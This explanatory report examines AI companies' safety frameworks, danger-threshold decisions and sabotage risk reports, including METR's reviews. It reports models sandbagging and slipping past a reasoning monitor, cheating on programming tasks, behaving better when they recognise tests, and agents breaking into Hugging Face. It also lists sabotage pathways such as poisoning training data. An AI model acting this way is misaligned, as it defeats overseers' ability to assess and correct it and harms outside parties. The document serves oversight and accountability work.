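Critics accuse Anthropic of dropping a promise just as it was about to become hard to keep, and the timing supports them. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had announced that its newest model did not cross the lower of its two automated-research thresholds, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Version 3.0 removed both that threshold and the obligation, leaving one much higher threshold. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

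Karnofsky replied that he had wanted the change since February 2025, before Anthropic's models had triggered even the ASL-3 safeguards. This makes it less likely that he was reacting to one awkward test result. It also means that Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 with the commitment intact while Karnofsky, who would lead the rewrite, was working to remove it. He conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

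Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one company could make things worse, because less careful competitors would then set the pace of development. The argument is reasonable, but it applied just as well in 2023, when the company made the promise. A better defence is that the promise had started to distort the company's judgement. If declaring a model dangerous would stop the business, people will find reasons not to do so. A company that doesn't have to stop can be more honest about the danger, and governments and the public can then act on what it reports.

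Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options, which were to keep the promise and pause, to keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or to drop it and explain why. They prefer the last. They still think dropping the promise makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that competitors will weaken their own policies without adding risk reports. The loss bothered them less than it bothered others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That supports the critics as much as the company, since a promise that informed people don't expect a company to keep mostly misleads everyone else.

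They also argue that Anthropic could have promised more without having to fall behind, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level. They note that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and no longer refers to cyber operations, both without explanation. Because Anthropic had explained at length why it ended the pause commitment, readers might easily have assumed that it had explained everything important.

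Later events provided a first test of the honesty argument. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the automated-research threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. According to Karnofsky, such a declaration would have required a pause or a slowdown under the old policy. The company made it days before selling shares to the public, when it had plenty of reasons to stay quiet, although the law also requires companies to warn investors about risks. This is some evidence that Karnofsky was right, but the models had also improved a lot, so Anthropic might have had to admit it under any rules. It may also have been slow to do so, since METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that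 the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

The declaration also exposed a gap in the new policy, which is that Anthropic can meet the threshold without having a model that triggers compulsory outside review. The policy requires that review for reports on a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But the company can meet the threshold based on expected progress, and it doesn't consider its newest released model to have crossed it.

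Anthropic's new openness did not reassure everyone. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public statement about the company's risk-taking that appeared the day before its shares went on sale and soon had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement.

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Defenders of version 3.0 can fairly point out that no rule forced Anthropic to do this. But the old commitment covered training as well as release, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls pausing AI development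 "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants development to slow down. Withholding a model from customers doesn't by itself stop Anthropic's researchers from using it to build the next one, which is the danger the automated-research threshold describes.

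## The first models judged to be at a danger threshold

Karnofsky's if-then formula describes a clear case, in which a model has a dangerous ability and its developer must have safeguards in place. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to apply their frameworks to models whose abilities were much less clear. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without deciding whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. OpenAI was unsure about its Astra model for more than three weeks before concluding that the model had reached its framework's highest danger level.

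### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, a model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in Anthropic's policy if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use them. Anthropic then had to switch from its baseline safeguards, ASL-2, to the stricter ASL-3 set. When Anthropic made the switch, it explained that it also had to do so if it had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

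Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's previous leading model, was far enough below the threshold, but it had improved at tasks resembling steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next leading model whether or not that model turned out to need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus. Some of the outside testers who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4 found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, telling TIME that someone could try to synthesize something like COVID with the model's help, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might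 be possible".

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May under ASL-3 safeguards. It said it was still determining whether the model needed them but could not rule that out, and that it might return to ASL-2. It called the decision precautionary and noted that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed.

Describing ASL-3 as a voluntary precaution for Opus 4 understates the rule. If Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model needed ASL-3, it can hardly have determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and without that determination the policy required ASL-3. A company can withdraw a voluntary precaution whenever it likes, but it has to follow a requirement until it has the evidence to lift it.

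Most of the new deployment safeguards target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's defences on many questions. Anthropic reasoned that making a weapon takes a long series of difficult steps, so a criminal would need the model's help repeatedly. A single fact that anyone can look up, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin, matters much less. The reasoning is sensible, but the threshold includes four kinds of weapon, and the classifiers that block dangerous answers at first covered only biological ones.

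Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met the standard. For example, it had expected to need 5–10% of its employees on security, and reported that 5.2% worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles. A year earlier, it had put a similar figure at about 8%.

### The footnote about insiders

Eight days before the release, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy, which changed the security half of ASL-3. That half requires the company to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

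The list of possible thieves includes Anthropic's own employees, but in a footnote the company limited this to "basic" insiders, meaning people without access to systems that process the weights. Employees who have such access, or who can request it for a limited time, count as "sophisticated" and fall outside the standard. The labels are misleading because they depend on access rather than skill. Even a junior engineer with no hacking ability counts as sophisticated if they can request temporary access to those systems.

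Critics complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirement just before it had to meet it, and that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exemption covered. Anthropic considered the change minor. It had a reasonable case for exempting some insiders, since it is very hard to stop people from stealing the weights when their jobs require access to them. It had also required a second person to approve every request for access, which made it harder for one person to steal the weights alone.

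Karnofsky's later account suggests that the footnote settled an argument inside Anthropic over whether the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access. Under the stricter reading, which the footnote ruled out, Anthropic might have had to delay Opus 4, prove that the model didn't need ASL-3, or release it in breach of the policy. The company may have been correcting a badly worded rule, relaxing a rule it was about to break, or both. The first explanation would be easier to believe if Anthropic had made the change a few months earlier.

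The dispute later extended to whether the exemption for insiders covers people who work for other companies. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argued that "insiders" can only mean Anthropic's own staff. On that reading, Anthropic still has to guard against employees of cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, including any who can reach the machines that process the weights.

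Obsolete also criticized Anthropic for abandoning its 2023 promise to define each safety level in advance. The company still announced that it had ruled out the need for safeguards at the next level, ASL-4, for Opus 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later added that the current policy did define the abilities that would trigger ASL-4. This was true, but the 2023 promise had also covered tests to warn of those abilities, and Obsolete pointed out that these were missing.

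### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 colleagues

By February 2026, Anthropic was having trouble with a second threshold, AI R&D-4. A model crosses this threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had a set of benchmark tasks for ruling this out, since a model that scored low enough on them clearly couldn't do the job.

Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had roughly reached the scores at which the tasks stop being useful for this purpose. High scores didn't show that the model could replace a researcher either, because most of the tasks are short, while a researcher has to stay on course through long projects and work with other people.

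Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 16 employees. None thought Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer with the tools available then or soon afterwards. However, some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Their view had some support, because an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's score on one automated test.

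A survey of 16 people can easily miss a minority view. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought that the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them almost one time in five. A larger survey would reduce that risk, but the respondents would still work for a company that wanted to release the model. The best argument for asking them is that few other people knew the job or the model as well.

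METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the survey as the main basis for Anthropic's judgement of the model's ability, and therefore of the risk. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi responded to Anthropic's reliance on the survey with "Yikes". In the second part of that review, thezvi still thought Anthropic had been right to release the model, but also thought its process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers about the next model.

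Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But the company repeated a warning from its previous system card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". It also thought that models with very good scaffolding were plausibly close to AI R&D-4. That is hard to reconcile with the test Anthropic had applied to Opus 4, which was whether the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

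The decision had little practical effect, though. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. When Anthropic launched the previous model, it promised to write a report meeting that standard for every more capable model, so that it wouldn't have to depend on "difficult and subjective" assessments. It kept that promise with a sabotage risk report and judged the risk to be very low but not negligible.

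If nobody can tell whether a rule applies, a good workaround is for the company to do what the rule requires anyway. But this works only when the requirement is easy to meet. A company might write an extra report to avoid an argument about a threshold, but it is unlikely to stop development for a year for the same reason.

The next weapons threshold, CBRN-4, was similarly hard to assess. In a trial that measured how much the model helped people with a biological task, Opus 4.6 was slightly less useful than its predecessor and made errors that would have ruined the procedure. The trial was much better evidence than a survey, but Anthropic still found its conclusion less clear than it wanted, partly because it lacked access to restricted information about who might build such weapons and what help they would need.

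The system card also discloses that staff were so short of time that they used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. A model with bad intentions could have exploited this to influence its own assessment, though Anthropic found no sign of such intentions.

### Claude Mythos Preview and a danger with no threshold

Anthropic's hacking tests had also become too easy for Opus 4.6. Given 30 attempts at each task, the model solved nearly all of one standard benchmark, and it showed abilities that the company had expected only later. No score could have triggered a safeguard, however, because the scaling policy had no formal threshold for hacking at any level. Version 3.0 of the policy, published later that month, didn't add one.

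In April 2026, Anthropic held back its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic withheld the model from general release based on its own judgement of the danger, since its policy had no hacking threshold that could have required it to do so.

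The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice.

This episode counts against the cynical view that companies hold back products only when a rule forces them to. But without a threshold, outsiders had no standard for judging when the restriction should end. In June, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Those safeguards may well have been adequate, but Anthropic had never committed to a definition of adequate safeguards for hacking.

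Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for hacking and an alarm set below it. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off this alarm for the first time. The model had not reached the threshold, but the company thought a new version might do so within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. It went ahead with the release. The alarm has the same purpose and the same weakness as the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy.

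### Astra and the rule to halt development

OpenAI's framework has two danger levels for each kind of risk. At the High level, the company must have safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it must have them even while it is developing the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, at all levels of severity. Such attacks are called zero-day exploits.
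- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at this level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified them when it published that version of the framework in April 2025.

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra automatically wherever the model could take actions, including during training.

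Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The framework's April 2025 wording was "halt", which is stronger. OpenAI could defend its partial pause by arguing that the rule didn't apply yet, because it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical but hadn't found that it was. It could also argue that it had already specified the necessary controls, even if it was still putting them in place.

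The second argument depends on the word "specified", because a company can specify a requirement without implementing it. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, and that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The company kept workloads on hold until they met the new requirements, which suggests that it wasn't using the wording to avoid implementing them.

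On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that the model met the Critical threshold and that OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly classed Astra as Critical while admitting that its safeguards weren't ready. It released the model on 3 September, and Astra has since become the subject of a legal complaint.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

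Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's code into working attacks. The score is weaker evidence of this skill than it looks, because Astra could use flaws it remembered from training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which it did this after failing to exploit the flaw it had been given. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws in the process.

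The most important tests used real software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, or core, and told it to break into both. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. Human experts watched for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to offer ideas.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also exploited the operating system within 12 hours, turning an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

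Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The first condition for Critical requires attacks on "many hardened" systems. OpenAI's experts described two successes against hardened software, and Irregular described none against targets it considered fully hardened. The two organisations may use "hardened" differently, and OpenAI may have withheld further evidence to protect software that still needs fixing. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued for a lower rating based on the published evidence. OpenAI's choice of the more restrictive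 rating makes its judgement more believable.

The ratings that placed a model below a threshold are harder to trust. OpenAI found that Astra was below Critical for biological weapons and below High for speeding up AI research. For biology, Astra scored below the danger score on all four of OpenAI's tests of the ability to design or predict changes in proteins and viruses. OpenAI called the danger scores preliminary and set three of the four with help from a survey of 14 outside experts. Like Anthropic, it used expert opinion to decide what counted as dangerous, although OpenAI's experts at least didn't work for the company.

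A model could also fail such tests deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 85% to 69%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag in secret, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

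Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they don't show that it sandbags by choice. But they do weaken every finding that Astra lacks an ability. They don't weaken the finding that it can hack, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser.

### The safeguards and the limited release

OpenAI prepared both for criminals using Astra to attack important systems and for Astra attacking them without being asked. Inside the company, it encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated risky work from the internet and required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely. For customers, it added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs while Astra works, so Astra may do some harm before the monitor stops it.

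OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more firmly. It refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further safeguards to catch the rest. Four outside firms attacked the whole system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had limited time with Astra and couldn't complete its tests of how well people can monitor the model when it works as an agent, the setting that matters most for hacking. The institute concluded from simpler tests that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether the model would do so.

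OpenAI put the strongest hacking functions behind an access programme called Daybreak, starting with a small group of testers. Most customers got the ordinary version of Astra, which could write demonstration attacks but almost always refused to. Defenders use these attacks to check whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to build one, compared with 92% with the "Daybreak Blue" level of access.

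OpenAI's leaders made the final decision that the safeguards were sufficient, after receiving a recommendation from an internal advisory group. The leaders can reject the group's advice, though a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

### When doubt is enough

The original formula required safeguards only after someone found that a model was dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied them while still unsure whether their models were dangerous. This is safer, because proof of danger may come too late.

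A rule that requires safeguards whenever a company can't rule out danger becomes harder to apply as models improve. Once a model passes every test that a harmless model would fail, the company can always say that it can't rule out the danger. It then has to apply the safeguards to every new model or find some other reason for confidence. Anthropic applied them to Opus 4, and for Opus 4.6 it looked to its staff for such a reason.

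A company also has some freedom over when it expresses doubt. Anthropic announced that it couldn't rule out the weapons threshold only after it had built the safeguards, when the admission would no longer delay the release. The doubt may have been sincere, and a responsible company should prepare early. But the case doesn't show what Anthropic would have said if the safeguards had been six months from ready. Astra is a better test because OpenAI admitted its doubt while some of its work still fell short of the new requirements, and it paused that work.

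### What the rules delayed

| Model | Finding | Known effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Weapons threshold not ruled out | No announced delay, but stricter safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AI R&D-4 not crossed | No announced delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No threshold for hacking | Restricted access, with a similar model on general release about two months later |
| Astra | Critical not ruled out, then confirmed | Delayed, with the strongest hacking functions limited |

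Astra is the only one of the four models that a company says it delayed because of a threshold in its framework. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI originally planned to release it, so they can't calculate the exact delay. But OpenAI announced its doubts on 7 August and released Astra on 3 September, so the threshold delayed the release by at most about four weeks.

Even this figure probably gives the framework too much credit, because OpenAI had another reason to slow down. Earlier in the summer, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a hacking test. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened its security. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) and OpenAI both describe this pause as a response to the break-in. OpenAI's August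 post cited both the break-in and Astra's hacking ability as reasons for slowing down, so readers could easily credit the framework with a pause that the break-in caused.

OpenAI also delayed some work that customers couldn't see. It held back its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August, and it was still holding back some smaller experiments when it announced Astra's Critical rating on 1 September.

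OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave few figures. The most useful is that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a job that runs on 1,000 chips needs about 200 more for monitoring. Unlike a pause, this is a continuing expense, and a competitor can avoid it by not monitoring its models. Anthropic reported only that its classifiers for Opus 4 added a "moderate" amount of computing.

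Astra took no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had never rated an earlier model as Critical, so the accident involved a model below the level at which the framework calls for a halt to development. At the time, OpenAI didn't monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. The company has since promised to revise the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release.

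## The first safety cases for language models and their outside reviews

The first safety cases for language models were templates and sketches for hypothetical systems. Anthropic then assessed the risk from Claude Opus 4, which customers were already using, and let outsiders read the confidential version of the assessment. A safety case should cover even a model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, which fell below OpenAI's threshold for a halt.

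### An argument from inability

In 2024, researchers working with the UK AI Security Institute published a template for the simplest kind of safety case, an inability argument. If a model can't do a particular kind of harm, nobody has to show that it is well behaved or that its safeguards work. The template deals with people who might use a model to attack computer systems. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, restate the top of the argument as a main claim with two others beneath it:

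- Main claim: deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
- Conventional attacks: the model would not make attackers who use known methods more capable in any realistic setting, even without its safeguards.
- Novel attacks: the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

The words "even without its safeguards" make the claim about conventional attacks demanding but useful, since someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards. To support the claim, a developer has to work out how attackers would use the model, test it on tasks that resemble those uses, and show that the testers tried hard enough.

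The claim about novel attacks is harder to support because nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. Feakins and colleagues object that the template places evidence directly beneath this claim, with no argument to connect the two. Low scores on known attacks suggest that a model can't invent new ones, but only if inventing them takes more skill than copying the old ones. That assumption is probably true, but critics can't easily challenge it when the template leaves it out.

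A board that receives such an argument also needs to know how far to trust it. Barrett's team compares this to judging a weather forecaster. If the forecaster's predictions of sun have come true 19 times out of 20, you can be 95% confident in the next one. AI developers have no such record, so the team tried to build up a confidence figure from the parts of the argument, using a method called Assurance 2.0.

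Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment of the cyber argument with seven components, all of which had to hold. They combined the components in two ways, by adding up the doubts and by multiplying the confidence levels. Both methods showed that 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in every component (seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%). With only 90% confidence in each, multiplying gives 48% for the fragment. A case with 70 such components would need about 99.93% for each to reach the same 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such levels, especially for judgements about the future.

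In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues aimed for a yearly chance of disaster below one in ten million. A 5% chance that the argument is wrong would make that target hard to support, because the real risk would depend almost entirely on what happens in that 5%.

The team also tried replacing human experts with a panel of language models that estimate the probabilities. Other people can reproduce this procedure, but the panel can repeat the same mistake. The team found credible numbers very hard to produce, but thought that trying to produce them improved the safety case.

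Confidence in a claim is higher when several independent arguments support it and only one of them has to be right. Two such arguments, each 80% likely to be right, would give 96% confidence. Anthropic's researchers had hoped to build roughly this kind of case.

### Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Sam Bowman, who led the work at Anthropic, explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the team originally planned to make three largely separate arguments. These were that the model isn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it doesn't intend any, and that the company would catch it if it tried. The team found that none was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models are already capable of "a lot of quite scary things". The argument about intentions almost worked, but the team couldn't rule out that a rare conversation could make a model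 depart from its normal character. No leading company had all the infrastructure needed to show that it would catch every serious attempt.

Anthropic (2025) listed nine pathways by which sabotage by Opus 4 could lead to a later catastrophe, and argued that each one was unlikely. They include tampering with safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and distorting the advice a government receives. The report concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It gave no probability, because Anthropic's staff didn't think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on one.

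Three general claims support most of the pathway arguments. The last column of the table gives the verdicts from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

| Claim about Opus 4 | Main evidence | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Capability tests, use inside the company, similar faults in earlier models | Agree |
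| 2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to | Three tests of sabotage skills, its general unreliability, experience with earlier models | Mostly agree |
| 3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations | An alignment audit before release, monitoring, and exercises in which auditors found deliberately planted faults | Mostly agree |

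Anthropic rated each pathway by how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would have to be. Frequent misbehaviour requires lasting bad goals, which claim 3 makes unlikely, and complex actions require skill and concealment, which claims 1 and 2 make unlikely. The claims help least with a harmful act that is simple and has to happen only once, such as leaking confidential information. Anthropic considered leaks the least well controlled of the nine pathways and the most likely to cause a significant incident, but also the furthest from catastrophe. In a small test, Opus 4 leaked nothing in 110 attempts, which is still compatible with a leak rate as high as 3%.

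No decision depended on the report. Anthropic published it five months after releasing Opus 4 and stated that its policy did not yet require such an argument. The pilot was therefore a worked example, although on a real product. By the time of publication, Anthropic had two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, that the argument didn't cover.

The work was still useful inside the company. The team spent most of the six months asking hundreds of people what would happen if the model did something strange, including who would see it and how fast they would respond. Bowman mentions a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the pathways. In more than two years of work on safety cases, including detailed exercises about hypothetical models, the team had not had to check such things.

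### Why Anthropic called it a risk report

Holden Karnofsky was one of the report's four main authors. In a post announcing it, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), he and his co-authors explained why they called it a risk report rather than a safety case. They said "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance, when they were only describing the risk as they saw it. Bowman later added that in other industries the term suggests rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics, and that AI safety has nothing comparable.

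Both reasons are honest, but the choice has a drawback. A safety case fails if it doesn't show that the risk is below the agreed level, whereas a company can publish an alarming risk report and still meet all of the format's requirements.

### One claim and METR's objection

METR saw much more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from the alignment tests, and written and spoken answers to its questions. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether theirs matched, but had done only one interview by the time it published.

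The most revealing exchange was about claim 2, that Opus 4 can't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. In one supporting test, Anthropic gave the model an innocent main task and a harmful side task, and told it to complete both without getting caught. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic admitted that it might not have gotten the model's best performance.

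Anthropic then used claim 2 to support other parts of the argument. It argued that if the model had secret motives, it would have needed to plan how to conceal them, and some of that planning would have appeared in its written reasoning. Nobody had seen such planning, so Anthropic concluded that the model probably had no secret motives.

METR objected that keeping quiet about a motive might not take any planning. A model could pick up the habit in training, particularly if its trainers had penalised it for writing down bad intentions. Such penalties could make a model write down bad intentions less often without making it less likely to have them.

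METR's checklist covered whether training had put pressure on Opus 4's reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The company blamed internal miscommunication, revised parts of the report and disclosed that its training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It also said that it had moved away from this kind of training with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

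The reply corrected the record but couldn't fix the evidence about Opus 4, because its training was over. So METR kept the objection in its final review as a "significant issue", meaning one that creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. Claim 1 therefore supports more of the case than its place in the table suggests, and it is the claim most likely to fail for a more capable model.

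Over the whole review, significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team also reviewed the report and, like METR, questioned some of the reasoning but accepted the conclusion.

One of METR's minor objections was that the exercises with planted faults had been too easy, because the faults were so broad that auditors were bound to notice them. This led to a question that Anthropic could test. It later trained three "overt saboteurs", versions of an internal model that delete data or make damaging changes to code, to see whether its audits would expose them. The experiment is sensible, but catching overt saboteurs wouldn't show that the audits can catch subtle ones, which was METR's worry.

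### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Opus 4.6 gave the same risk rating as the pilot. The verdicts below come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| Claim | Main evidence | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have coherent dangerous goals | Similarity to Opus 4.5, a scan of training tasks for harmful incentives | Mostly agree |
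| 2. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Simulated scenarios, study of the model's internal workings, monitoring, outside tests | Agree |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Freshly generated test scenarios, tests of hidden reasoning | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | A staff survey, tests of sabotage skills | Agree |

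Anthropic's argument had changed since the pilot. Opus 4 had been poor at working on a side task unnoticed, whereas Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6, when told to do this, was significantly better at it than earlier models. The company still cited the model's limited abilities, but it now relied more on the expectation that the model had no bad goals to hide.

METR agreed with claim 2, which is merely that the assessment found nothing. That result is reassuring only if the model is unable to fool the assessment. This is claim 3, and METR was uncertain about it.

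METR had two main reasons for doubt. First, Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how often this happened or what difference it made. Second, Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in ways that the alignment assessment missed. For instance, METR caught the model cheating in 19 runs of its software tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR hadn't checked the two models in the same way. Cheating on a programming task is very different from sabotage, but an assessment that misses one kind of misconduct may miss others.

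METR also criticised how the sabotage report presented its staff survey. The report said that none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question. But if Anthropic followed up only with people who gave the worrying answer, it could correct only answers that overstated the model's abilities. METR also thought that the follow-up might have put pressure on those employees.

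METR still agreed with the overall rating, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but it fits the method poorly, because the developer is supposed to write a safety case before release to inform the release decision. METR's official review began only after the launch.

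Anthropic revised its report within a week of receiving METR's draft. In an updated review, METR (2026) dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, including that Anthropic had said too little about which abilities sabotage would require. The objections to claim 3 remained, which isn't surprising, because running the missing experiments may take much longer than clarifying an argument. Anthropic also hadn't restored a condition from the pilot that METR wanted back, although this would have been easier. Under that condition, the pilot would have ceased to apply once another major AI developer started using Claude at scale.

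In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that its side-task test had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors elsewhere in the report.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of METR's review. It didn't use the veto, and METR rephrased only one minor point to protect confidential information. But readers of a favourable review can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published. METR disclosed the arrangement and wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

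### The wider reports of 2026

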